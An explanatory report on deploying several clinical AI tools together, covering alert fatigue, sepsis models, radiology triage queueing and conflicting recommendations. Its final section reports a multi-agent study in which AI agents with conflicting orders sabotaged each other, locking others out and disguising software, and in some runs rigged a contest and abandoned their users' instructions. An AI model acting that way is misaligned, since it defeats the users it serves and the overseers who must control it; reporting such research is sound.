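The most useful study of how people react to alerts is *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017). They analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013, which contained about 1.27 million reminders (for example, for vaccines or screening) and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient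 within a year.

Both figures come from comparing clinicians' averages. They don't show that an individual doctor becomes 30% less likely to accept reminders with each extra one per visit, because clinicians who get more reminders may differ in other ways. If each extra reminder did have that effect, going from one per visit to five would cut acceptance by about three-quarters (0.7⁴ = 0.24).

The same clinicians accepted a smaller share of drug alerts, less than 1%. Earlier studies that Ancker and colleagues cite found that clinicians override, or dismiss without following, between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. Many overrides are sensible, for example when a patient has taken the flagged combination safely for years, so a high override rate alone does not prove that anyone missed a real danger. More broadly, there is no agreed measure of alert fatigue. Ray and Wilson (2026), who reviewed earlier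 systematic reviews, conclude that its criteria are poorly defined.

The Epic Sepsis Model provides more direct evidence about learned models. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model sent alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert. Doctors were already treating most of the patients whom the model correctly flagged, and only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

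The second version outperformed the first at all four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, across 227,091 hospital visits. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But to catch one case in the 12 hours before it began, staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. The study did not measure how staff responded to the alerts. A commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

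All of these studies concern one alerting system at a time. No published study appears to have counted the live alerts that several AI tools send to the same staff, or measured how the response changes when a hospital adds another tool. The head-scan comparison comes nearest, but its tools ran on stored scans, so they did not interrupt anyone. When Järlevi and colleagues estimated how well a radiologist would do with a tool's help, they assumed that he or she would dismiss every false alarm and accept every true one. Alert fatigue puts that assumption in doubt. *When AI becomes extra work* (2026), another commentary, argues that the burden on clinicians worsens when they use several AI tools, often from different vendors. This is plausible, but for now a hospital has to support it with its own counts.

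### Too many, too often wrong, or repeated

Staff might ignore an alert because they get too many, because most are wrong, or because they have seen the same one before. Each needs a different remedy, but most studies can't separate the causes because a poor tool usually produces all three.

The cleanest evidence on the effect of message volume alone comes from outside hospitals. Ancker and colleagues describe a randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text. For each additional message per week, the odds that recipients remembered a message's content fell by 41%. Because the researchers assigned the frequency at random, differences in the recipients or the quality of the messages are unlikely to explain the result. However, the trial measured recall of public health messages, which is very different from responding to a sepsis alert.

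Evidence from hospitals on the effect of the number of alerts is mixed. In the New York data, clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, by a factor of 1.91 for each extra drug alert. The researchers suspect that patients taking many drugs explain this. Ancker and colleagues also cite a review and a later study that found no link between the volume of drug alerts and the share overridden. Seeing more patients made no difference either. But in a study of warfarin alerts that they cite, the only factor associated with overrides that experts judged inappropriate was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time, which is close to alert stacking.

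A fall in the override rate does not by itself show that staff pay more attention to more accurate alerts. After a children's hospital removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, but the removal alone could have caused this. Suppose pharmacists overrode 93 of every 100 alerts and accepted 7. If the hospital removed a hypothetical 50 alerts that they always overrode, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without changing their behaviour. A better measure is how often staff respond to the alerts that were there both before and after.

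"Repeated" can mean two things. One is that staff gradually get used to an alert. Ancker and colleagues looked for this in six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance dropped after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by then. In an earlier study, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to establish whether staff generally get used to alerts.

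The other meaning of a repeated alert is the same alert for the same patient, and here the pattern is stronger. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats. For drug alerts, the figure was 99.9%. Fatigue may explain some of this, but a doctor who had a good reason to override an alert the first time usually still has it the second time.

A hospital can use its own logs to partly separate the explanations. For each alert, it records how many others the same person received in the previous hour, whether the alert was correct, and whether it was a repeat. It can then compare responses to correct, first-time alerts in quiet and busy hours. If people respond to these alerts less often in busy hours, improving accuracy alone may not be enough. The comparison is imperfect because staff also have sicker patients and less time during busy hours.

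Asking staff whether they feel fatigued is less reliable. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one interviewee reported no fatigue because the alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them.

### Reducing the load without losing true alerts

The simplest remedy is to decide how many alerts staff can handle and adjust the tools to stay within that limit. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes that a clinical team should agree on such an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, a tool scores each patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day, producing 120 scores daily. If 5% of the scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day. If they will accept only two, the alert rate has to be 1.7% or lower.

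That budget covers one tool. If five tools on the same schedule share the two alerts, only 2 of 600 scores (0.33%) can trigger an alert. Some of the tools would then hardly ever alert, so the hospital has to choose which of them may interrupt anyone at all. Nobody has to make that choice if the hospital approves each tool separately.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of an alert budget shared across tools. Even a single tool may not keep to its budget. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), which predicts low blood pressure during surgery, cautions that the alert rate on new data need not match the budget set in validation. If alerts exceed the budget, the software should still let them through, and the overrun should prompt a review of the thresholds. A daily cap would be less safe, because a patient who deteriorates after the last permitted alert would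 get none.

Replacing a poor tool is often the easiest way to make room in the budget. At equal sensitivity, Mehta and colleagues' model sent 0.03 alerts per patient per day, compared with 0.10 from the older tool. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports a larger drop at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, where a machine-learning system for drug safety generated almost 100 times fewer alerts than the rule-based system. The new alerts were five times as relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. Before switching off an old system, a hospital should check which of that system's correct warnings the new one would miss.

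Setting thresholds jointly allocates the alert budget more precisely. Suppose that lowering the sepsis threshold would find one more true case for every 10 extra alerts, while the image tool's last 40 alerts found only one. Moving 40 alerts from the image tool to the sepsis tool would lose one true case and gain four. The hospital can keep moving alerts until one more would do equal good in either tool, with each case weighted by the harm of missing it. Tuning each tool separately can't achieve this, because the value of one tool's alert depends on how much good a doctor could do by spending the same time on another tool's alert.

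The estimate should also account for staff capacity. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models sepsis alerts sent to a physician assistant who can monitor only a limited number of patients per shift, including those already under treatment. It shows that the model with the best overall accuracy score does not necessarily do the most good under such a limit. False alerts take up places that later patients may need. The next section covers delays to patients whom no tool has flagged.

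Higher thresholds miss more true cases, and a few studies have measured how many. In *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016), the developers chose a cutoff meant to avoid alert fatigue, and the alert caught 76% of cases instead of the planned 80%. An earlier alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. The loss in sensitivity can be worthwhile if staff respond to a larger share of alerts. If they had responded to half of the alerts at 80% sensitivity, they would have acted on 40% of true cases. At 76%, they would need to respond to just under 53% of alerts to act on as many.

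Warning before more emergencies can require disproportionately more alerts. Mehta and colleagues' model produced 0.03 alerts per patient per day when it warned before 38% of emergencies, but nearly seven times as many when it warned before 80%. A hospital also cannot copy a threshold from elsewhere, because the four health systems using the second Epic model needed cutoffs ranging from 14 to 37 on its 100-point scale to reach the same 60% sensitivity.

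Merging duplicate alerts is attractive because it seems to have no drawbacks. Within one tool, it means silencing repeats for a time. Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated an 8-hour silence after each Epic alert and found that it substantially reduced the total, although most of the remaining alerts were false. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) compared silences of 2, 4, 6 and 12 hours for a set of simple threshold rules. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, rose from 10.5% with a 2-hour silence to 34.3% with a 12-hour silence.

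However, a patient in intensive care can get much worse in twelve hours. The New York clinicians' behaviour also suggests that some repeats are useful. They accepted about 48% of repeats when they had accepted the first reminder, and about 12% when they had overridden it. A silence should therefore end early if the patient's score rises sharply, and it should apply to only one condition, so that a sepsis alert can't silence a kidney warning.

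Merging duplicate alerts across tools can leave most of the added alerts in place. At two medical centres in Boston, the drug-safety system that Sheba uses generated 10,668 alerts, and the existing software would not have produced 68.2% of them. If the centres had run both systems and merged every duplicate, staff would still have had about 7,300 additional alerts. Diagnostic Imaging proposes a "consolidator" algorithm that would combine the results of every tool reading the same scan and show only those that fit the patient's situation. The consolidator would also need validation and, as the article acknowledges, an update whenever one of the underlying tools changed. It could also discard the only correct result.

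Sorting alerts into tiers of urgency keeps them all but lets only the serious ones interrupt. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that single-site studies have found tiers feasible. But the San Francisco monitors already had four tiers, from a continual triple beep to a silent message, and still sounded 187 times per bed per day. One reason was that the hospital had set the alert for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, to beep, although the manufacturer's default was a silent message. Patients with persistent atrial fibrillation became a major source of excess alarms.

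Each supplier defines "high" urgency differently, so one group in the hospital needs to assign the tiers for all the tools. The same review mentions software that learns which alerts each prescriber usually dismisses and hides them. This is riskier than fixed tiers, because a doctor who habitually ignores a valid warning would stop seeing it.

The last option is silent display, which puts a score on a dashboard or list for staff to consult when they choose. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) notes that this reduces interruptions but can make the information less visible and less useful. Its example is a ranked list of patients at risk of harm from their medicines, which pharmacists work through. Such a list suits a risk that develops over days and a team whose job includes reading it.

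Sepsis alerts are poor candidates for moving to a dashboard. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) describes a study of another sepsis alert, TREWS, at five hospitals. When clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours, patients' mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment. The study did not randomize response times, so some of that difference may reflect the patients or the staff on duty. Even so, before a hospital moves its sepsis alert to a dashboard, it should establish who will check the dashboard during night shifts and how often.

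## Setting the reading order when several tools sort one queue

Image triage tools, which move suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue, can help without interrupting anyone. Most look for a single urgent condition. Hospitals use these tools on head scans, chest X-rays and scans for blood clots in the lungs, according to *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review. In one study it cites, the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19.

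A tool that only changes the reading order doesn't give the radiologist more time. If one scan jumps ahead of six others, each of the six waits longer by the time it takes to read that scan. The patients who wait longer are mostly those the tool was never meant to find, so testing it only on its target patients will not show these delays.

### How much longer the unflagged scans wait

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of the loss. Suppose that one radiologist takes *S* = 10 minutes on average to read a scan and is busy a share *ρ* = 0.8 of the time. Scans arrive at random, reading times vary widely (they follow an exponential distribution), and the radiologist always finishes the scan in hand before starting another. If the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, the average wait before reading begins is

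*W* = *ρS* / (1 − *ρ*) = 8 / 0.2 = 40 minutes.

The 8 minutes in the numerator is the average time left on the scan in hand when a new one arrives, counting zero when the radiologist is free. Now let a tool flag a share *p* of all scans, and suppose that flagged scans take no longer to read than the rest. The average waits become

flagged: *W*₊ = *ρS* / (1 − *pρ*)

unflagged: *W*₋ = *ρS* / [(1 − *pρ*)(1 − *ρ*)]

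A flagged scan waits only for the scan being read and any flagged scans already in the queue. An unflagged scan waits for everything ahead of it and for any flagged scans that arrive before its turn.

| Share of scans flagged | Flagged wait (minutes) | Unflagged wait (minutes) | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | 40 |
| 20% (one tool) | 9.5 | 47.6 | 40 |
| 40% (two tools) | 11.8 | 58.8 | 40 |
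| All | 40 | – | 40 |

The first tool seems worthwhile, since flagged patients wait about 30 minutes less and the others wait less than 8 minutes longer. The second tool adds another 11 minutes to the wait for unflagged patients and slightly delays the patients flagged by the first. Neither tool changes the average wait, but more reading capacity would shorten it. If the radiologist were busy 70% of the time instead of 80%, the average would fall to 23 minutes.

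Patients whom a tool misses wait longer than they would if the hospital had never bought it. With a sensitivity of 90%, the first tool cuts the average wait for its target condition to about 13 minutes, but it misses one in ten of those patients, who wait 47.6 minutes. Adding the second tool raises their wait to 58.8 minutes.

Because the average is fixed, there is a simple test of who gains. A group of patients waits less than before if the tools flag a larger share of that group than of the whole queue, and longer if they flag a smaller share. (This holds when all flagged scans share one priority class and reading times are equal.)

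A single tool for a rare condition does almost no harm by this measure. At one US hospital, scans showing a clot in the lungs made up only 0.32% of everything the radiologists read. A typical clot tool would have flagged about 0.5% of that queue, which in the example above would add about ten seconds to the wait for unflagged scans.

But the flagged share can rise quickly as tools check for more conditions. In January 2026, Aidoc (2026), a supplier of these tools, announced US clearance for a product that brings 14 conditions into one workflow. Fierce Healthcare's *FDA clears 11 new indications for Aidoc's triage solution* reports a mean specificity of 98% for the 11 newly cleared uses. That is good for one condition, but a product that checked a scan for ten conditions, with independent errors, would wrongly flag about 18% of patients who had none of them.

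### The multi-QuCAD experiments

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have built software for these calculations. The first version, QuCAD, handles one tool and one disease. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) describes how QuCAD places each simulated scan in two parallel queues, one with the tool and one without, and compares the waits. With the same 10-minute readings and 80% workload as above, a tool with 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity cut the 40-minute wait for patients with the disease by about 36 minutes. That figure assumes that the radiologist stops reading the current scan whenever a flagged one arrives.

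In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) extended the software to several tools and conditions. The user of the extended version, multi-QuCAD, enters the types of scan, how common each condition is, how long reading takes, how busy the radiologist is and how accurate each tool is. The user also chooses one of two protocols and whether the radiologist finishes the current scan before turning to one with higher priority. Under the priority protocol, the radiologist reads all flagged scans first, in order of arrival. Under the hierarchical protocol, the hospital ranks the conditions by urgency, and scans flagged for the top condition go first.

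| Experiment | Conditions in the queue | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked brain artery, subdural haemorrhage | One, for blocked arteries | Patients with blocked arteries gain; subdural patients lose, but by less |
| 2 | The same two | One for each | Both groups gain |
| 3 | The same two, plus subarachnoid haemorrhage | The same two | The first two groups still gain; subarachnoid patients wait much longer |
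| 4 | Nine invented conditions across five types of scan | Four | The four conditions with tools gain |

A subdural haemorrhage is bleeding beneath the brain's tough outer covering. A subarachnoid haemorrhage is bleeding into the fluid-filled space around the brain, often from a burst artery.

The researchers found no published figures for the mix of scans in the three brain experiments, so they assumed that 30% were angiograms, which show the arteries, and 70% were plain head scans. Blocked arteries appeared in 12.5% of the angiograms, and subdural haemorrhages in 21% of the plain scans. The third experiment added subarachnoid haemorrhages, in 5.3% of the plain scans. Reading a scan took 30 minutes on average. The researchers set the tools' accuracy by averaging the results of FDA-cleared products: 12 for blocked arteries (sensitivity 92%, specificity 91%) and 12 for bleeding (94% and 93%).

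They then varied the radiologist's workload and the tools' thresholds. For each setting, they ran 1,000 trials of 10,000 simulated patients and compared the results with queueing formulas. The fourth experiment used randomly chosen inputs because it was meant to check whether the formulas and the simulation still agreed in a complicated queue. The formulas and simulation did agree, which shows that the calculations are consistent but is little evidence of whether a hospital behaves like the model.

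Ranking the conditions had a modest effect, increasing the time saved for patients with blocked arteries and reducing it for subdural patients. In the earlier worked example, where two tools each flag a different 20% of scans, ranking would cut the wait for patients flagged by the first tool from 11.8 minutes to 9.5 and raise it to 14.0 for those flagged by the second. Unflagged patients would wait 58.8 minutes either way.

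The third experiment matters most to anyone approving a second tool. The researchers ranked subarachnoid haemorrhage as more urgent than subdural, but subarachnoid haemorrhage had no tool, so most of these scans ended up at the back of the queue. If the radiologist is busy 80% of the time and finishes each scan before starting the next, the study's inputs and queueing formula give a delay of about 20 minutes on top of a two-hour wait. With only the artery tool installed, the delay would have been about 6 minutes.

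Both tools worked as intended, and each saved its own patients about 80 minutes. But together they flagged about 23% of the queue and only about 7% of the subarachnoid scans, so the subarachnoid patients as a group were bound to wait longer. Both tools would have looked successful if evaluated separately.

The 7% were false positives. The subdural tool checks every plain head scan, and it sometimes flags a subarachnoid haemorrhage as a subdural one. The label is wrong, but the scan still moves up the queue, so the radiologist sees it sooner. In the fourth experiment, patients with one condition that had no tool of its own also had their scans read slightly sooner, because two tools with high false-positive rates checked the same type of scan.

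When Mastrianni and colleagues loosened the subdural tool's threshold, the delay for subarachnoid patients eventually became a time saving, but subdural patients lost part of their own saving. On the study's inputs, this would require the tool to flag nearly half of all plain scans without a subdural haemorrhage, so no hospital should rely on this effect. Improving the tool can also do harm, because eliminating its false positives would increase the subarachnoid delay from about 20 minutes to 22.

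The size of the delay depends heavily on the inputs. Waits in the model are proportional to reading time, so with 10-minute readings the 20-minute delay would be 6 or 7 minutes. If the radiologist were busy 90% of the time, it would be about 50 minutes. (Anyone repeating these calculations should use the study's formula for ranked classes. The one it prints for a single shared class without interruptions actually gives the waits with interruptions.)

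The experiments also assume a single radiologist, which makes both savings and delays as large as they can be, although the simulation can handle more radiologists. Two further assumptions are that the tools err independently of each other and that a patient has at most one condition per type of scan. The accuracy figures for the subdural tool come from products that detect bleeding inside the skull in general, and such a product might well flag subarachnoid haemorrhages too. Subarachnoid haemorrhage is therefore better taken as a stand-in for any urgent problem that a hospital's tools don't look for. Most importantly, nobody has yet checked multi-QuCAD against a real department with several tools, because the researchers could not get the necessary data.

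### Waiting times in real departments

The single-tool version has had one such check. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared reporting times before and after an academic hospital installed a tool for clots in the lungs, using 11,252 scans. During working hours, the average time to report a scan with a clot fell by 22 minutes, from 68.9 to 46.7, while QuCAD had predicted a fall of 30 minutes. At night and on weekends, when scans arrived less often, the time fell by about 3 minutes, which could easily be chance, and QuCAD had predicted 2.

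The match is encouraging, but it tests the model less strictly than it appears to. The hospital's records did not show how many radiologists were available, so the researchers ran the model with two to five and compared the hospital's results with the prediction for three. With four, the model predicted almost no saving in working hours. The researchers also discarded nearly a third of the original scans because the report was recorded as finished before the scan. They timed only patients with clots, not the patients whose scans were moved back in the queue.

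Studies disagree about whether these tools save time, which is unsurprising if adding or removing one radiologist can change the result. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues cite one study in which the median time to report clots that nobody was looking for fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes, and another that found no significant change. Yale researchers reported in April 2026 that a clot tool had improved neither reporting times nor length of stay, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026).

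A randomised trial gives stronger evidence about what happens after the report. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) switched prioritisation on or off by day at five English hospital trusts and analysed 93,326 chest X-rays. Radiologists could see the AI's findings on all days, so only the reading order differed. Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47.0 hours to 34.1, but the median time to a follow-up CT scan was 53 days in both groups. The time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference well within chance. The researchers suspect that the hospitals lacked the capacity to arrange the next tests sooner.

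The fall in the median is consistent with the fixed average in the queueing example, because moving some scans far forward and the others slightly back can lower the median without changing the average. The trial's design may also have exaggerated the effect. More than half of the X-rays waited over a day for a report, so flagged scans from "on" days could overtake scans from "off" days and lengthen the waits in the comparison group. Separate results for flagged and unflagged scans would have helped to settle this, but they were not published.

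*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports times by urgency. Eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival and, after a four-week break, reread them in an order set by AI. The median time from the start of the session to the finished report fell from 563 minutes to 19 for critical X-rays, and from 672 to 64 for normal ones.

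Sorting alone could not have sped up every class. In the second round, the radiologists also used a tool that drafted reports, which cut the median reporting time per scan from 2 minutes to about half a minute. That change is too small to explain a twelvefold drop in the overall median, so the conditions of the two sessions probably differed as well. The study does show that radiologists reached the critical scans first, with the normal ones well behind, though there were only 28 critical scans. Sridharan and colleagues warn that normal scans might wait longer than before in a department with fewer radiologists.

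As of late 2025, Mastrianni and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how much longer patients wait when triage tools move them back in the queue. Neither the English trial nor the Singapore study measured waits for patients with an urgent condition that the tools did not look for. A hospital with several tools could measure this itself by comparing the waits of flagged and unflagged patients whose final diagnosis was urgent.

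### What the department must decide

Ranking the flagged conditions makes sense if a few minutes matter much more for one than for another. The stroke team and the neurosurgeons may not agree on the order, so somebody with authority over both has to settle it. The ranking should also include conditions without a tool. The original QuCAD model includes scans that a doctor has asked the radiologist to read at once, and ranks them above every flagged scan. A patient with a sudden, severe headache, the typical sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, needs that route more once the hospital installs tools for other conditions.

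Interrupting the radiologist saves flagged patients a little more time. In the worked example with one tool, their wait would fall from 9.5 minutes to 1.9, while other patients' wait would rise from 47.6 minutes to 49.5, including time lost to the interruptions. Saving nearly 8 minutes may be worthwhile for a stroke patient. Thompson, Levine and colleagues cite an analysis in which 3.9% of patients had less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment began, though reading a scan sooner does not always lead to earlier treatment.

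The model also assumes that a radiologist can return to a half-read scan without losing time. If that isn't true, interruptions lengthen the average wait, and frequent ones risk alert fatigue. On-screen notices may also be ineffective. At a Texas medical centre, pop-up messages about suspected brain bleeds had no effect on waits, but moving the scans up the list did, according to Health Imaging's *AI tells radiologists which CTs to read next*. It seems reasonable to re-order silently by default and allow interruptions for one or two conditions.

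Thresholds should be set jointly because the best setting for one tool's patients is too loose for everyone else. In the first multi-QuCAD experiment, loosening the threshold saved patients with blocked arteries more time until the tool wrongly flagged about 20% of angiograms without a blockage. By then, subdural patients were waiting up to 15 minutes longer. Loosening it further reduced the time saved for artery patients and pushed the subdural delay towards 50 minutes. A department with other urgent patients in the queue should therefore stop well short of 20%, and review the setting whenever it adds a tool.

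The department should also set a maximum wait, after which an unflagged scan moves to the front. The multi-QuCAD experiments did not test such a rule, so the department has to base the limit on the hospital's own records. In the worked example, 13% of scans would wait more than 90 minutes even with no tools, and 44% would wait more than 30. A 30-minute limit would undo much of the sorting, while a 90-minute limit would mostly affect scans that flagged ones keep overtaking. If many scans reach the limit every afternoon, the department needs another radiologist on that shift.

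## Deciding which tool prevails when recommendations conflict

Conflicting recommendations are harder to settle than the order of a radiology queue, because a doctor who follows one tool has to reject at least part of the other's advice. Reordering a queue delays some patients, but the radiologist still reads every scan.

### Three kinds of conflict

Two tools can answer the same question differently. Järlevi and colleagues compared three brain-bleed detectors. The weakest found 108 of the 176 bleeds and the best found 159, so they must have disagreed on at least 51 scans with a bleed. They also raised 105 and 39 false alarms, respectively, so they disagreed on at least 66 scans without one. In each disagreement, one of the tools was wrong, and an expert could work out which.

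Two tools can also serve different goals. For the 74-year-old patient with suspected sepsis, the sepsis alert might suggest a large volume of intravenous fluid to restore her blood pressure. The kidney-injury model might come with advice to limit fluid, because failing kidneys cannot remove the excess, which may collect in her lungs. Both risk estimates may be right, and making either tool more accurate would not settle how much fluid to give.

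Agents can also make conflicting changes to a shared object, such as a file, a booking or a bed. Suppose one agent assigns the last free bed to a patient in the emergency department, and another, which schedules operations, assigns it to a patient coming out of surgery. If each agent rechecks the bed list every few minutes and restores its own assignment, they could keep reassigning the bed all afternoon.

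| Conflict | What the logs show | What staff see |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, different answers | Opposite results for one scan or patient | Often a single alert, because a tool that finds nothing usually sends no message |
| Different goals | Two valid outputs and no error, perhaps followed by an order that a doctor placed and then cancelled | Two instructions that work against each other |
| Agents acting on one object | Successful actions in each agent's log, but repeated reversals in the object's own history | A booking or file that keeps changing |

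A doctor who gets a bleed alert from only one of two detectors can't tell whether the other found no bleed, failed to run or never received the scan. When two tools check for the same finding, the hospital should therefore display negative results as well as positive ones.

### What people do with conflicting advice

No study seems to have measured clinicians' accuracy, speed and confidence when two AI tools with different goals gave them opposing recommendations. The closest evidence comes from studies of doctors choosing among one system's suggestions, members of the public advised by several AIs, and radiologists settling disagreements between a tool and a colleague.

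*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 228 US critical-care physicians chose doses of fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for up to six difficult written cases. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible choice. One group saw a single AI recommendation, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI.

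| Advice | Physicians' choices that were optimal | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw several options picked one of them far more often than unaided physicians did, whether the options were good or poor. Those who saw one poor recommendation often moved to a neighbouring dose, which tended to be better. Some physicians found the options confusing, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". The only statistically significant difference was between showing one recommendation and showing options to avoid, so the experiment is weak evidence that doctors do better with one recommendation than with several.

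In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people recruited online in Japan each made 50 predictions, such as whether someone earned over $50,000. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five simple AI models, and answered again. Every model was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three models than with one in two of the three tasks, and five gave no further benefit.

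When three advisers agreed on a wrong answer, participants who had started with the right one kept it only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task. That rose to 60% to 75% when one of the three dissented. But dissent also made participants less willing to switch to a correct majority. When five advisers split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy in any task. Participants' confidence rose slightly after advice in most conditions, regardless of the number of advisers.

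None of the panels had two members, so the experiment did not test the even split that occurs when two tools on a ward disagree. The participants were also predicting facts about strangers rather than treating patients.

Breast screening offers better evidence about disagreements between a tool and a colleague. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports on 54,991 women whose mammograms went to two radiologists and an AI tool. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, a consensus discussion was held on whether to recall the woman. When only one radiologist had flagged it, 14.2% of the women were recalled, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. When only the AI tool had flagged it, 4.6% were recalled, and 22% of those recalled had cancer.

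The cancer rate may have been higher after AI flags partly because the radiologists recalled women only for the most convincing ones. Still, 1.0% of all AI-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.5% of flags from one radiologist alone, even though the radiologists dismissed far more of the AI's flags in their discussion. It is unclear how many women whose flags were dismissed had cancer, because they had no further tests at the time.

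In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) followed such disagreements for longer. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two English screening centres and replaced the second radiologist's original opinion with an AI tool's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, settled 8,732 cases across the original and AI arrangements. The researchers knew which women had later developed cancer.

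Before arbitration, the radiologist or the AI tool had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that would cause symptoms before the next screening, compared with 15.4% for two radiologists. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%, so most of the gain disappeared. The readers who arbitrated overruled the AI tool on 93 women with cancer. Some of these rulings were understandable, because the tool had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases with a known tumour location. The readers also correctly rejected 2,307 of the tool's 3,124 false alarms.

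Telling reviewers whether an opinion came from a person or an AI tool may help them correct its errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings by an AI tool or a colleague for 220 women. They corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew which it was, and 13.6% when they did not. They were better at correcting the tool's errors, mainly its false alarms, than a colleague's. But the tool raised so many false alarms that final accuracy was still lower when it was the first reader (80.8%) than when a colleague was (85.0%).

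Whether a clinician should yield to a tool depends on both the clinician and the tool. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a preliminary study from Singapore, the AI tool was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. By contrast, in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which tested a tool on children with brittle bones, radiologists were right in 76 of the 86 cases where most of them disagreed with the tool. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians accepted the tool's differing diagnosis in 395 of 499 conflicts. They were right 96% of the time when they accepted it and 32% of the time when they rejected it. These studies don't provide a general rule, so a hospital needs to count its own disagreements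 and record who was right.

People may also favour whichever adviser recommends doing less. In a survey reported in *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology*, more than three-quarters of eye doctors and medical students said they would follow an AI tool that advised against surgery. When the tool recommended surgery and the clinician did not, 91% sided with the clinician. The cases were hypothetical, but the same preference could be dangerous in sepsis, where withholding treatment may do more harm than giving it.

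### Anthropic's experiments with agents

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI company Anthropic studied what happens when agents have incompatible instructions and nobody has decided which should prevail. Three copies of the same Claude model ran on separate virtual machines. Each had to rewrite the same Python program, stored on a fourth machine, in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. The researchers watched each group for four hours and ran the test 120 times per model.

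Agents from every model behaved similarly at first. When they found that something was undoing their work, they quickly assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's access to the machine and disguised their own software. In some runs, one agent won by locking the others out, and in others, all but one gave up. But some agents worked out that the others had different orders, and they apologised, removed the harmful code, agreed a truce and asked for a person to step in.

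The outcome of the conflicts depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, and Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Most conflicts between Opus 4.8 agents, or between Mythos agents, ended within two hours. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out, then undid the lockout and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can use force sooner.

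Agents that agree on how to settle a conflict can still fail to do what their users asked. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then conceded and abandoned their users' instructions. Two hospital agents could likewise agree to settle a dispute over beds using a criterion that no doctor would accept.

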